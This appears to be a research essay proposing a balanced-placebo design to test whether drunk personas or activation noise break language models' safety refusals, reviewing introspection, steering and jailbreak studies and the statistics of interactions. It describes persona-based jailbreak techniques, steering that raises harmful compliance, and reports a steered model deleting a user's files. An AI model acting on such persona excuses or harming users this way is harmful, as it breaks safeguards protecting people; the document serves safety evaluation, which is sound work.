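All four should write in clean prose, so that typing errors don't affect the result. If expectation matters most, the drunk guest and the con artist should break the most rules. If excuses matter most, the drunk guest and the patient should. The labels in the table are guesses about what the model has learned, so the experimenter should first ask the model what behaviour people expect from each character and what they would forgive.

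### Inventing a drug

An invented drug has no reputation except the one the experimenter gives it. Suppose two copies of a model learn that "velorine" makes people slur their words and lose their balance. One copy also learns that nobody blames velorine users for what they do, and the other learns that everyone holds them fully responsible. The experimenter then gives each copy a persona prompt saying that it has taken velorine. Since both copies learned the same physical effects, only a learned script should make them behave differently.

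Models can learn such associations. In a 2023 study that Marks and colleagues describe, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples. Tan and colleagues used examples to teach a model that Alice answers in capital letters and Bob in Spanish, then used the names as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct description, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect.

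Teaching the social rules through separate documents takes more work than putting them in the persona prompt, but it avoids telling the model in the prompt that nobody will blame it, which is close to inviting it to misbehave. The experimenter should also repeat the test with the rules swapped between two invented names, in case one name sounds more sinister. A positive result would show that a model can use a learned excuse, but not that it does so when it plays a drunk person.

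### Holding the drinker responsible

An experimenter can also try to remove the excuse from the drunk persona itself by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that people are fully responsible for what they do when drunk. The sentence shouldn't forbid anything, because a model might follow a prohibition in any role. Even mentioning responsibility could trigger behaviour the model learned in safety training, so the experimenter should add an equivalent sentence to a sober persona prompt.

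Suppose the sentence lowers compliance from 45% to 25% in the drunk condition and from 10% to 5% in the sober one. The drop is 15 points larger in the drunk condition, but this may not be evidence of an excuse, because sober compliance could fall by at most 10 points. In log odds, the drops are 0.90 and 0.75, which are nearly equal, so the sentence may be little more than a general reminder. The comparison would be fairer with requests that the sober persona also answers about 45% of the time.

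The experimenter could also ask the model moral questions while it is in the role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses pairs of opposing statements, such as that shoplifting is morally wrong and that it is a smart way to save money. If a model playing a drunk still says theft is wrong but helps someone steal, the role has more likely given it an excuse than changed its values.

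### Other languages and customs

Different societies have different rules for drunkenness, so if a model's misbehaviour is a learned script, it should vary with the setting. *Drunken Comportment* describes the Papago as peaceful on ceremonial cactus wine and often violent on whiskey. An experimenter could compare the model's behaviour in these two settings using only one language, but would first have to check that the model knows about the difference.

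Safety training may work less well in some languages, so comparisons between languages should use the gap between drunk and sober compliance in each one, not drunk compliance alone. A model writing in a language also may not follow the norms of the people who speak it. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models with moral questionnaires, criticises researchers who uncritically use models as substitutes for human subjects. If the drunk persona had the same effect in every language, the model might have learned one culture's script.

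### Does the misconduct stay within limits?

If drunk people follow a learned script, we would expect them to break some rules and keep others. We would therefore expect a model playing a drunk persona to help with insults more readily than with a careful fraud. These invented compliance rates show how the pattern could differ between causes.

| Condition | Insults | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 5% | 5% |
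| Drunk persona | 50% | 10% |
| Con artist persona | 15% | 45% |
| Noise in the activations | 30% | 25% |

Noise should break whichever refusals are weakest, while a role should mostly produce misconduct that suits the character. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that characters can differ in this way. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire led to factual errors.

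Incompetence could produce a similar pattern, because a drunk character may be too confused to plan a fraud. The judge should rate willingness separately from the quality of the help. A character whose script rules out fraud is likely to refuse, while one who is merely confused is likely to agree but help badly.

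## Can a model be told one thing and given another?

To compare a drunk persona with noise in the activations, an experimenter must be able to apply each without the other. Two of the four groups in a balanced placebo experiment depend on a false belief. In the placebo group, the model must believe that someone has altered it when nobody has, and in the anti-placebo group, it must believe that it is normal when it has been altered. Here, "believe" can simply mean that the model answers and acts as it would if the claim were true, including on matters the prompt didn't mention.

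### Asking, asserting and hinting

"Answer as a very drunk person" is a request that makes no claim about the model, so the model has nothing to believe or doubt. A model can follow the instruction perfectly and still answer "no" when someone asks out of character whether anything has changed its processing. Alcohol researchers tell their placebo group that the drinks contain alcohol, rather than asking them to act drunk. The persona prompts that Shetty and colleagues used are therefore a poor substitute for a placebo, whatever they reveal about role-play.

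An assertion is closer to a placebo. "Researchers have added noise to your activations in this conversation" could be true or false, and researchers do this to open models. "You are drunk" is also an assertion, but a chatbot can't drink, so the model will probably treat it as another request to play a part.

The groups told they are normal need a sentence of the same length saying that researchers have left the activations unchanged. Otherwise, only some prompts would mention researchers and activations, which could by itself affect the answers. Even a denial may arouse suspicion, because people rarely mention noise just to say there isn't any. An additional group that is told nothing about noise would therefore be useful.

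A model may believe the assertion and still behave as usual, because it hasn't learned what behavior noise is supposed to excuse. Teaching it about an invented alteration through separate documents, as with the imaginary drug velorine, would show it what behavior that alteration is supposed to excuse without stating this in the prompt.

The experimenter can also hint at a change instead of stating it, for example with a log at the top of the conversation recording that a noise setting is on. A hint makes the experiment's purpose less obvious, but the model may miss it. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) told two large open models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, then replaced the models' reply of "Ok" with an out-of-place word such as "Bread". The models never took this as a sign of an injection unless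 there really was one. A strange reply alone is evidently not enough to make these models believe that someone has altered them.

### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Even a credible assertion can change behaviour by revealing what the experiment is about. The psychiatrist Martin Orne called such cues demand characteristics. His experiment in *The nature of hypnosis* (Orne, 1959) showed how easily people pick up an expected behaviour. Two classes attended nearly identical lectures on hypnosis, each with a demonstration. In one class, the hypnotised volunteers showed a stiffness of the dominant hand that doesn't normally occur under hypnosis. Experimenters who didn't know which lecture each student had attended later hypnotised nine students from each class. Five of the nine who had seen the stiffness showed the same one-sided stiffness, and none from the other class did.

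Orne also repeated an experiment in which hypnotised people judged coins to be larger when told they were poor than when told they were rich. He suspected that the subjects had guessed the hypothesis. Two raters read interviews with the subjects, without seeing their size estimates, and rated what each subject thought the experiment was testing. The ratings matched the subjects' size estimates more often than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.015 for each rater).

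A model that reads about noise and then receives a harmful request has similar cues. It may infer that researchers are testing whether noise breaks its refusals, and comply because that seems to be the expected result. It may also refuse because the request looks like a safety test. In both cases, the statement about noise would affect the model's behaviour by prompting a guess about the experiment rather than a belief about its own state.

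An experimenter can interview models much as Orne interviewed students. After recording the answer to the harmful request, they can copy the conversation and ask in the copy what the researchers hope to find, so the question can't influence the answer. Orne warned that some people work out the hypothesis only during the interview. The same could happen with a model, so a correct guess is weak evidence by itself. It is more worrying if the model complies in the same runs where it guesses "noise should make me comply".

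### Subjects who only pretend

Orne's more powerful control was a group of people pretending to be hypnotised. For the coin experiment, a colleague asked 11 students to fake hypnosis and fool Orne, who knew that some subjects might be faking but not which ones. Seven others were really hypnotised. The two groups produced the same pattern of coin judgements, so the pattern could arise without hypnosis.

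It proved essential that the hypnotist not know who was faking. In *The simulation of hypnosis*, Orne (1971) recalls watching students he had told to fool his colleagues and noticing a dozen or so blatant mistakes. When he went back to hypnotising people without knowing who was faking, he still couldn't tell the groups apart. He also didn't coach the pretenders, because they were there to show what an unhypnotised person could work out from the situation.

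A model could serve as a pretender too. The experimenter would tell it that nobody has altered it and ask it to convince a judge that researchers have. The experimenter would also tell it that the judge will read its answers without knowing which models have been altered. The prompt shouldn't describe how altered models behave. The experimenter would compare this model with one that has been told, falsely, that researchers have altered it.

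If a model told it is altered and a model pretending to be altered comply with harmful requests equally often, the experiment can't separate belief from performance. As Orne stresses, such a match wouldn't prove that the group not asked to pretend was also performing. If the model told it is altered does something the pretender doesn't, such as asking the user to double-check its arithmetic, performance is a less likely explanation.

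This control has weaknesses that Orne's didn't. He recruited pretenders from people whom several hypnotists had failed to hypnotise, so they were unlikely to become hypnotised while pretending. There is no equivalent way to choose a model that can pretend to believe something but can't actually believe it. Pretending is also a form of role-play, so the instruction may itself weaken refusals. If the pretender complies more often than the other model, that is better evidence about the effect of role-play than about the effect of belief.

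Pretenders can also show whether subjects can tell they are being tested. In one of Orne's studies, people received a suggestion to run a hand through their hair whenever they heard the word "experiment" in the next 48 hours. A secretary used the word on two separate days. None of the pretenders responded on both days, which suggests they didn't realise she was part of the study. An experimenter could tell a model to act altered only when it thinks researchers are testing it. If a harmful request makes the model act altered, that request is too obviously part of an experiment.

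### Do models notice a change to their activations?

The anti-placebo group fails in people because they can feel the alcohol. Whether it fails in models depends on whether they detect a perturbation, which several teams have tested.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject thoughts into them and asked whether they detected one. On some trials he injected a vector representing a concept, such as dust or poetry. A model succeeded only if it reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, but counted any claim to have noticed something, whether or not the model named the right concept.

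| Study | Model | What researchers added | Reported an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Concept vector | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 |
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Random direction, about four times as strong | 9 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Concept vector | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
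| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Concept vector | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |

The random directions matter most here because they are much closer to a treatment with no meaning. Opus 4.1 rarely noticed them, and only when they were strong. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in three smaller models. The models had to say which of ten words, if any, researchers had altered. The models often found the right word when the change was a concept vector, but did worse than guessing when it was a random direction of the same size.

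Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters did not detect when a run had been altered. He calculated that their answers would pick out the altered run from a pair, in which the other was a sham run with nothing changed, 50.07% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A simple classifier reading the activations of two of the models identified altered runs with accuracies of 75.0% and 95.8%, so the information was present inside those two. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, so the test could pick up detection when it occurred.

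Other small models have seemed better at detecting injections. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model which of several sentences contained an injected concept. With the best combination of layer and strength, it chose correctly about 88% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But in a version with ten sentences, averaged over many combinations, it was right only 16.8% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Both tests also used concept vectors, which models seem to detect more easily than random directions.

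So it may be easier to fill the anti-placebo group with models than with people. In the invented experiment on rude remarks, if the deception failed for 9% of anti-placebo drinkers, the estimated told effect would fall only from 3 to 2.82 and the given effect would rise from 2 to 2.18. The failure rate for models could be even lower, because Lindsey told the model that an injection was possible, whereas an anti-placebo prompt would deny it. However, his most capable models were generally the best at noticing injections, and Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so an experimenter working with a newer model should measure its detection rate rather than rely on this one.

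### Silence doesn't mean nothing happened

A model can also respond to a perturbation without reporting it. In every run of Ferrara's experiment that could be scored, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but it was less confident in that answer when something had. Comparing its confidence in an altered and an unaltered run correctly identified the altered one 64.7% of the time.

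*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), a later study, shows a much larger gap between behaviour and report. Ferrara steered models along a direction associated with descriptions of pain. Qwen2.5-32B could press either a button that deleted a user's files or one that did nothing. It never chose deletion without steering, but chose it 38.4% of the time with steering. In 2,880 other steered trials, it never named pain when asked what had changed, although a classifier could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly using the activations just before the report.

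This looks like a successful anti-placebo group, in which the treatment changes behaviour but the subject doesn't report it. That reading needs caution, partly because the pain direction carries meaning and so isn't a clean counterpart to ethanol. Also, all 17,640 reports from the 32B model without further training in the main experiment stated that nothing had changed, so they may reflect a fixed response rather than a failure to detect the treatment. Removing a trained denial of feelings from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B didn't solve the problem of fixed responses. Under one wording, that model reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90% of runs in every condition, including the sham runs.

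The steered text could also reveal the treatment. At the highest dose, an unsteered model shown the pain-steered answers as someone else's writing labelled 15% to 79% of them as pain, depending on which model wrote them. In a long conversation, a perturbed model might similarly infer from its own earlier replies that something is wrong. Measuring compliance in the first reply avoids most of this problem.

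### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Models that report injections may only be reporting that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a third condition, which they called "gaslight", to Lindsey's experiment. They told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations alone.

When the only answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original test, detecting a fair number of injections with very few false alarms. But they also labelled many of the gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also largely passed the original test and failed the harder one.

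As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the models have no access to their activations, because a model could know a good deal about its state without knowing what caused it. The confusion is still a problem for a balanced placebo experiment, since a drunk persona might lead a model to report that someone has altered its activations even though the prompt made no such claim. An experimenter couldn't tell whether a model that answered "yes" had believed an assertion, noticed some noise, or reacted to an unusual prompt. The groups therefore need the same persona text, or none, so that only the assertion about the model's state differs.

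### When a perturbation makes a model suggestible

A harder problem arises if perturbing a model makes it more likely to accept what the experimenter says. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of this in Qwen3-235B. They told the model that on half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. With a concept vector added at one layer and strength, it answered yes 29% of the time. They also told it that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials. Without an added vector, the model always denied that this was happening, but with one added at the same layer and strength, it agreed in 16.3% of its coherent replies.

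The steering didn't make the model agree with everything. It almost never said that penguins live at the North Pole or that Australia is larger than Asia. It seems to have become more willing to accept strange claims that the experimenter had presented as possible, which is what the told factor consists of. At the layers the researchers compared, it still reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with any of these false claims, so suggestibility doesn't explain all of the detection.

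In a smaller model, the bias was more general. Hahami and colleagues measured how much an injection raised Llama-3.1-8B's preference for "yes" over "no" when they asked about an injected thought and when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases were almost identical (*r* = 0.999), so the model's apparent ability to notice an injection was just a shift towards "yes". Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1.

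A shift towards "yes" could also raise harmful compliance directly, which is another reason to compare refusals of harmful and harmless requests.

Suggestibility could create a false interaction between what a model is told and what it is given. Suppose noise alone adds 5 percentage points to harmful compliance, and a model's belief that it has been altered adds 20. Of the models told that they are altered, 40% believe it without noise and 70% with noise. None of the models told that they are normal believe they are altered. If 5% of the control group comply, the results are as follows.

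| | Given noise | Given no noise |
|---|---|---|
| Told it is altered | 24% | 13% |
| Told it is normal | 10% | 5% |

By the formulas for the four groups, the given effect is 8 points, although noise alone adds only 5. The interaction is 6 points, but only because noise increases the number of believers. It doesn't show that noise makes permission more powerful, since each believer is affected equally with or without noise.

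Measuring belief in each group can reveal this. Dividing the told effect by the share of runs in which the model believes the claim gives (13 − 5)/0.4 = 20 points without noise and (24 − 10)/0.7 = 20 points with it, so the interaction disappears. This correction assumes that the runs in which the model believes the claim would otherwise have behaved like the rest, which may not be true.

### Manipulation checks for models

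The correction also fails if the measure of belief has the same bias towards "yes". One remedy is to ask one copy of the conversation whether its processing has been altered and another whether its processing is normal. Then

belief = ½ × (share answering yes to "altered?" + share answering no to "normal?").

If noise adds the same number of "yes" answers to both versions of the question, the changes cancel out. Suppose half of the models believe the claim, and noise raises the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 60% for both versions. The formula gives ½ × (60% + 40%), which is still 50%.

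How the options are labelled affects a model's answers even without a perturbation. When Zou and colleagues left Llama-3.1-8B unaltered, it wrongly reported a change in about 3% of runs if the ten words were labelled with letters in alphabetical order, and in about 87% if the labels were shuffled digits. An experimenter should try several formats on unaltered models and choose one with few false alarms.

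The experimenter also needs to confirm that the perturbation affected the model. Two vectors of the same length can disrupt a model by very different amounts, so in the pain study Ferrara scaled random directions until they changed the model's next-token probabilities about as much as the pain direction did. The size of that change is a better measure of dose than vector length, and it complements tests of unrelated skills.

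The table lists the checks for belief and detection. The experimenter should ask all the questions in copies of the conversation, so the answers can't influence the main result.

| What to check | How | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model believes the assertion | Ask both versions of the belief question in all four groups | Belief hardly differs between the models told they are altered and those told they are normal |
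| Whether it notices the perturbation | Compare reports of a change in the anti-placebo and control groups | More reports in the anti-placebo group |
| Whether the perturbation makes it suggestible | Make absurd claims in the same format, with and without noise | Noise increases agreement |
| Whether its replies reveal the perturbation | Ask an unperturbed copy which replies came from an altered model | The copy chooses correctly more often than chance |
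| Whether it has guessed the purpose | Ask what the researchers hope to find | Compliance follows the guess |
| Whether it could be performing | Add a group told to pretend | The pretenders behave like the models told they are altered |

A null result needs enough runs to be convincing. If none of 100 perturbed models reports a change, the true rate could still be about 3%. Fine-tuning a separate copy to report the perturbation, as Ferrara did, also helps. If that copy can't report it either, the question or the scoring may be at fault, and the null result is weak evidence.

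## How would a balanced placebo safety evaluation be built and read?

A balanced placebo safety evaluation would give a model the same harmful requests under four conditions: a drunk persona alone, a real perturbation alone, both, and neither. No published study seems to have done this with a perturbation that carries no meaning, so the full design is still a proposal. Existing work covers three of the four conditions, but in separate experiments.

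| Cell | Closest existing evidence | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Unsteered models (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0% |
| Told only | Drunk persona prompt (Shetty and colleagues) | 21% to 90% |
| Perturbed only | Random steering (Korznikov and colleagues) | 1% to 13% |
| Both | None | Unknown |

These figures can't be combined as if they came from one experiment. Shetty and colleagues counted vague but willing replies as successes, while Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent replies as safe. Korznikov and colleagues also didn't tell the models what state they were in, whereas in the anti-placebo cell the model must be told it is sober.

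Two studies have crossed prompts with steering, but both steered along directions that carry meaning. Li and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness, which raised its attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak template raised it to 80%. The templates banned apologies or specified the opening words, but assigned no role. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used an evil persona, under which steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to 95%. The same steering produced 45% compliance in the ordinary Assistant. If the unsteered Assistant refused everything, the interaction would be 95 − 0 − 45 + 0 = 50 points. But the steering seems to strengthen whichever character is active, so it acts more like a second persona prompt than like ethanol.

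Two papers outside safety research offer parts of the design. *Steering Awareness* (2025) told models that researchers were injecting one concept while injecting another, but measured only whether the models noticed. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compared a mood-setting writing task with steering at four strengths, but never combined the two in one run. It did include a useful control, in which the steered and unsteered runs had the same prompt and differed only in the vector.

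### Setting up the cells

The experimenter needs a model with downloadable weights in order to change its activations. They split the harmful requests into two sets, using one to choose every setting and saving the other for the final results, much as Chowdhury and colleagues did. They also pair each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one, as in that study, to detect any general tendency to comply.

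Next, the experimenter chooses the dose of the perturbation by its effect on general ability, before looking at any harmful replies. Picking the dose that yields the most compliance would favour lucky results. Compliance is also a poor guide to dose because it can fall as the dose rises. When Korznikov and colleagues tried random steering on a single bomb-making request, Falcon3-7B's compliance peaked at 3% and then dropped, because heavier steering produced nonsense. Two doses would be sensible, one that lowers exam accuracy by less than a point and another that lowers it by about five.

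Gaussian noise also suits the anti-placebo cell because models rarely report it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), noise as large as a concept vector raised the probability of answering "yes" to a question about an injection by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vector. Under one of the 16 prompting conditions, however, noise raised it by 10.9 points, so the experimenter should check detection with the exact prompts they plan to use.

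The table lists the prompts, each of which the experimenter would run with and without the perturbation.

| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Drunk persona, and a matching sober persona | The effect of the role (main comparison) |
| Statement that researchers have altered the activations, and one that they haven't | Whether belief has an effect without a role |
| Neutral text of the same length | Whether any added text would do |
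| Typing errors only | Whether style is enough |
| Sober but uninhibited persona | Whether lack of restraint is enough |
| Instruction to pretend to be altered | Whether the model could be performing |

The drunk and sober prompts should have the same length and tone, and both should ask for correctly spelt replies, even though this may weaken the drunk role a little.

### Why a role needs a baseline of harmless changes

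Any change to a prompt can change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of answers, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They argue that every edit is a compound treatment, combining the intended change in meaning with incidental changes in wording.

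They then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported that patients' gender and style of writing influenced models' medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect significantly larger than that of paraphrasing, and all 5 involved the same change, which made the writing more colourful. Repeating the original prompt to measure random variation would not have been a sufficient check, because 14 of 24 comparisons exceeded that variation, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing.

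The baseline also has to match the size of the change. On one question, paraphrasing that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of answers, while paraphrasing that altered 60% changed 14%. A drunk persona adds several sentences, so a fair baseline adds the same amount of neutral text. Extra text can help by itself. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) found that relevant French–English vocabulary notes raised a small model's scores by 2.33 points, and unrelated ones raised them by 2.60.

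The experimenter should also write perhaps ten versions of each persona. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) simulated people with different levels of trust and blood pressure, and found that two set-ups differing by one sentence gave interactions in opposite directions. With only one wording of the drunk persona, an experimenter can't tell the effect of drunkenness from the effect of that wording. But paraphrases can also change the meaning of a role, as when "very drunk" becomes "tipsy" and the described dose falls. The baseline then becomes too demanding and could hide a real effect.

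Yang and colleagues checked their method with one change that should alter the model's answers and one that shouldn't. Swapping the patient's gender and then asking whether the patient was male changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, while making the patient a year older had no clear effect. A safety evaluation could use a jailbreak known to work on the model as the change that should have an effect, and a new name for the drunk character as the change that shouldn't.

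### Five outcomes and a judge that can't see the style

The experimenter should measure five outcomes separately:

- whether the model refuses
- whether the reply contains usable harmful content
- whether the model, in a copy of the conversation, can tell harmful requests from their harmless twins
- how well it does on unrelated questions
- whether it keeps to a requested format on harmless tasks.

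Refusal and harmful content need separate ratings because many replies are neither a refusal nor useful help.

Automated judges are a serious weak point. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437. Some of these replies came from attacks that try thousands of variations until one gets through, which makes false alarms more likely, so a judge may do better on ordinary role-play. But the labellers also counted any reply that tried to comply as harmful, even if its instructions wouldn't work. If they had counted only usable content, the judge would have done even worse.

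If the judge's error rates differ between cells, they can create a false interaction. Suppose the true rates of harmful replies are 2% with neither manipulation, 30% when the model is only told it is drunk, 12% when it is only perturbed, and 40% with both. The true interaction is 40 − 30 − 12 + 2 = 0. Suppose also that the judge catches 90% of harmful replies in every cell, but wrongly flags 2% of safe replies in the first three cells and 10% in the last, because the replies there are so garbled. The measured rates would be 3.8%, 28.4%, 12.6% and 42.0%, giving an interaction of nearly 5 points that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

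One remedy is to have another model rewrite every reply in the same plain style before the judge sees it. *Know Thy Judge* found that rewriting replies as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges it tested, and a human annotator's labels for the rewritten replies all matched the original labels. Drunken or perturbed text could be harder to rewrite, because the rewriting model might turn a useless ramble into clear instructions or leave out the harmful part. Evaluators should therefore compare some originals with their rewritten versions, and label a random sample of replies from each cell, including ones the judge passed as safe, to measure the judge's error rates.

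### When the interaction changes sign

The choice of scale can reverse the apparent interaction. In this invented example, the perturbation has a larger effect under the drunk persona when measured in percentage points but a smaller one when measured in odds.

| | Not perturbed | Perturbed | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober persona | 2% | 12% | +10 | 6.7 |
| Drunk persona | 30% | 45% | +15 | 1.9 |

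With logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], the two interactions are

in points: 45 − 30 − 12 + 2 = +5

in log odds: logit(0.45) − logit(0.30) − logit(0.12) + logit(0.02) = −1.25.

The signs differ because "no interaction" means something different on each scale. If the two effects added up in points, 40% of requests in the cell with both would get harmful answers. If they added up in log odds, 74% would. The observed 45% is above the first prediction and below the second. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* also defines an interaction on risk ratios. With no interaction on that scale, the predicted rate here would be 0.30 × 0.12 / 0.02, or 180%, which is impossible.

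A theory of how refusals fail can justify a choice of scale. If the persona and the noise each reduce a model's preference for refusing by a fixed amount, log odds are a natural choice. If they are separate ways of breaking a refusal, and either one is enough, then 0.70 × 0.88 / 0.98, or 63%, of refusals should survive both. That predicts 37% compliance, so on this account the interaction is positive. The four rates alone aren't enough to tell which theory is right. *Annual Research Review*, on developmental disorders, recommends differences in rates for public health and a multiplicative scale for mechanisms in which one factor acts after another. By the same logic, percentage points are the right scale for estimating how many more harmful answers users would get.

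An interaction is called removable if it disappears on another scale, as *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains. An interaction in which the effect changes direction isn't removable. For example, if noise raised compliance under the sober persona and lowered it under the drunk one, the interaction would appear on all of these scales.

The experimenter should choose the main scale before seeing the results, then report all four rates and both interactions with their intervals. In the example, a fair summary is that the combination led to a slightly higher rate of harmful answers than expected from the two separate increases, but it is unclear whether the persona and the noise reinforce each other.

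The log-odds figure also depends heavily on the rarest outcome. If the cell with neither condition had a rate of 4% instead of 2%, the interaction would shrink from −1.25 to −0.54. If that cell had no harmful answers, its log odds would be undefined. One solution is a Bayesian analysis with mild priors. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) uses priors that make log-odds effects larger than about 4 very unlikely.

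### How many requests it takes

For *n* independent requests per cell and rates near *p*, the standard error of the interaction in points is √[4*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*².

With *p* = 0.25 and *δ* = 0.10, each cell needs about 590 requests. *JailbreakBench* has 100, so an evaluation using it would detect a 10-point interaction only about one time in five. The smallest interaction it could reliably detect is about 24 points.

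Detecting the invented 5-point interaction would take about 1,830 requests per cell. With 590 per cell, the 95% interval would be 5 ± 6 in percentage points and −1.25 ± 0.67 in log odds. Only the log-odds result would be statistically significant, and it is negative, so a researcher who reported log odds alone might conclude that noise interferes with the drunk role.

*Personas Are Not People* found an ambiguous interaction in an initial run with 829 simulated people, so it increased the number to 6,632. The larger run showed a clear overall effect of trust but did not show the interaction the study was looking for.

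Using the same requests in every cell reduces the number needed. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing differences question by question when two models answer the same questions. For an interaction, the experimenter computes

*Dᵢ* = (both) − (told only) − (perturbed only) + (neither)

for each request *i*, and averages the results. If the outcomes in any two cells have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of *Dᵢ* is half what it would be with independent requests, and about 295 requests are enough.

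Sampling several replies to each request also helps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But more replies can't remove the variation between requests, and ten rewordings of one request don't count as ten requests. Miller found that accounting for related questions could make standard errors three times as large.

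The same applies to random directions. Suppose their effects on compliance have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the experimenter uses the same random direction to steer every reply, the estimated effect of random steering has a standard error of at least 5 points, no matter how many requests are tested. With 100 directions, the part of the error that comes from the choice of directions falls to 0.5 points.

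### Analysing the four cells together

A mixed logistic model can handle all of these sources of variation at once. With *T* = 1 for the drunk persona and *G* = 1 for the perturbation,

log odds of harmful compliance = *β*₀ + *β*₁*T* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃*TG* + *uᵢ* + *wⱼ* + *vₖG*,

where *uᵢ* is how readily the model answers request *i*, *wⱼ* is the effect of wording *j* of the persona, and *vₖ* is the extra effect of random direction *k*. The interaction is *β*₃. A fuller version would let the persona and the perturbation affect some requests more than others.

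The term for each request matters a lot. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a similar model to jailbreak attempts and found that the log odds of success had a standard deviation of 1.92 across prompts. A prompt one standard deviation above average therefore had almost seven times the average prompt's odds of success. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) at first included a term for each question's subject but not for each question, which made the standard errors about a fifth larger than necessary.

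*β*₃ describes the interaction for a given request, and it is usually further from zero than the figure calculated from overall rates. The experimenter should therefore also report the interaction in percentage points, after converting the statistical model's predictions to percentages and averaging them over requests.

Four cells also allow six pairwise comparisons. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, testing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs. A standard correction reduced this to 4%. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applies such corrections and estimates sample sizes for comparing two models, but an interaction needs its own sample-size calculation. The simplest approach is to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

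### Showing that something has no effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that the persona or the noise has no effect. An equivalence test can support the claim that any effect is negligible. The experimenter decides beforehand which effects count as negligible, for example anything between −5 and +5 points, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% interval lies within that range. With rates near 25% and a true interaction of zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires about 640 independent requests per cell for a range of ±10 points and 2,570 for ±5.

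The range also depends on the scale. *Gene‐to‐Population Level Responses to Multiple Stressors on the Rocky Shore*, an ecology study, treated interactions within 5% of no effect as mild, including odds ratios from 0.95 to 1.05. At a compliance rate of 25%, multiplying the odds by 1.05 adds about one percentage point, so this range is much stricter than ±5 percentage points.

Equivalence tests can also support "no effect" for the wrong reason. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* found in simulations that these tests favoured equivalence when most scores were at the bottom or top of the scale. If a model refuses every request in all four cells, the test will support "no effect" even if the persona has made the model much less inclined to refuse. The experimenter should use the development set to find kinds of request that the model answers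 only some of the time.

### What each pattern of results would support

The perturbed cells can show that damage is enough to break refusals, but not that a persona works by causing damage. They are mainly useful as a reference for how damage affects the model. Suppose the drunk persona and some level of noise both produce 12% harmful compliance. If the noise also lowers exam scores and harm recognition but the persona does not, the persona is not acting like general noise.

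| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The drunk persona beats all the control prompts, while harm recognition and skills stay intact | Permission, though narrow damage to refusal remains possible |
| The drunk persona lowers harm recognition and skills as noise does, even when the prompt asks the character to try hard | Impairment |
| Noise lowers compliance under the drunk persona only, and replies stay coherent | Permission, because the role seems to need undisturbed computation |
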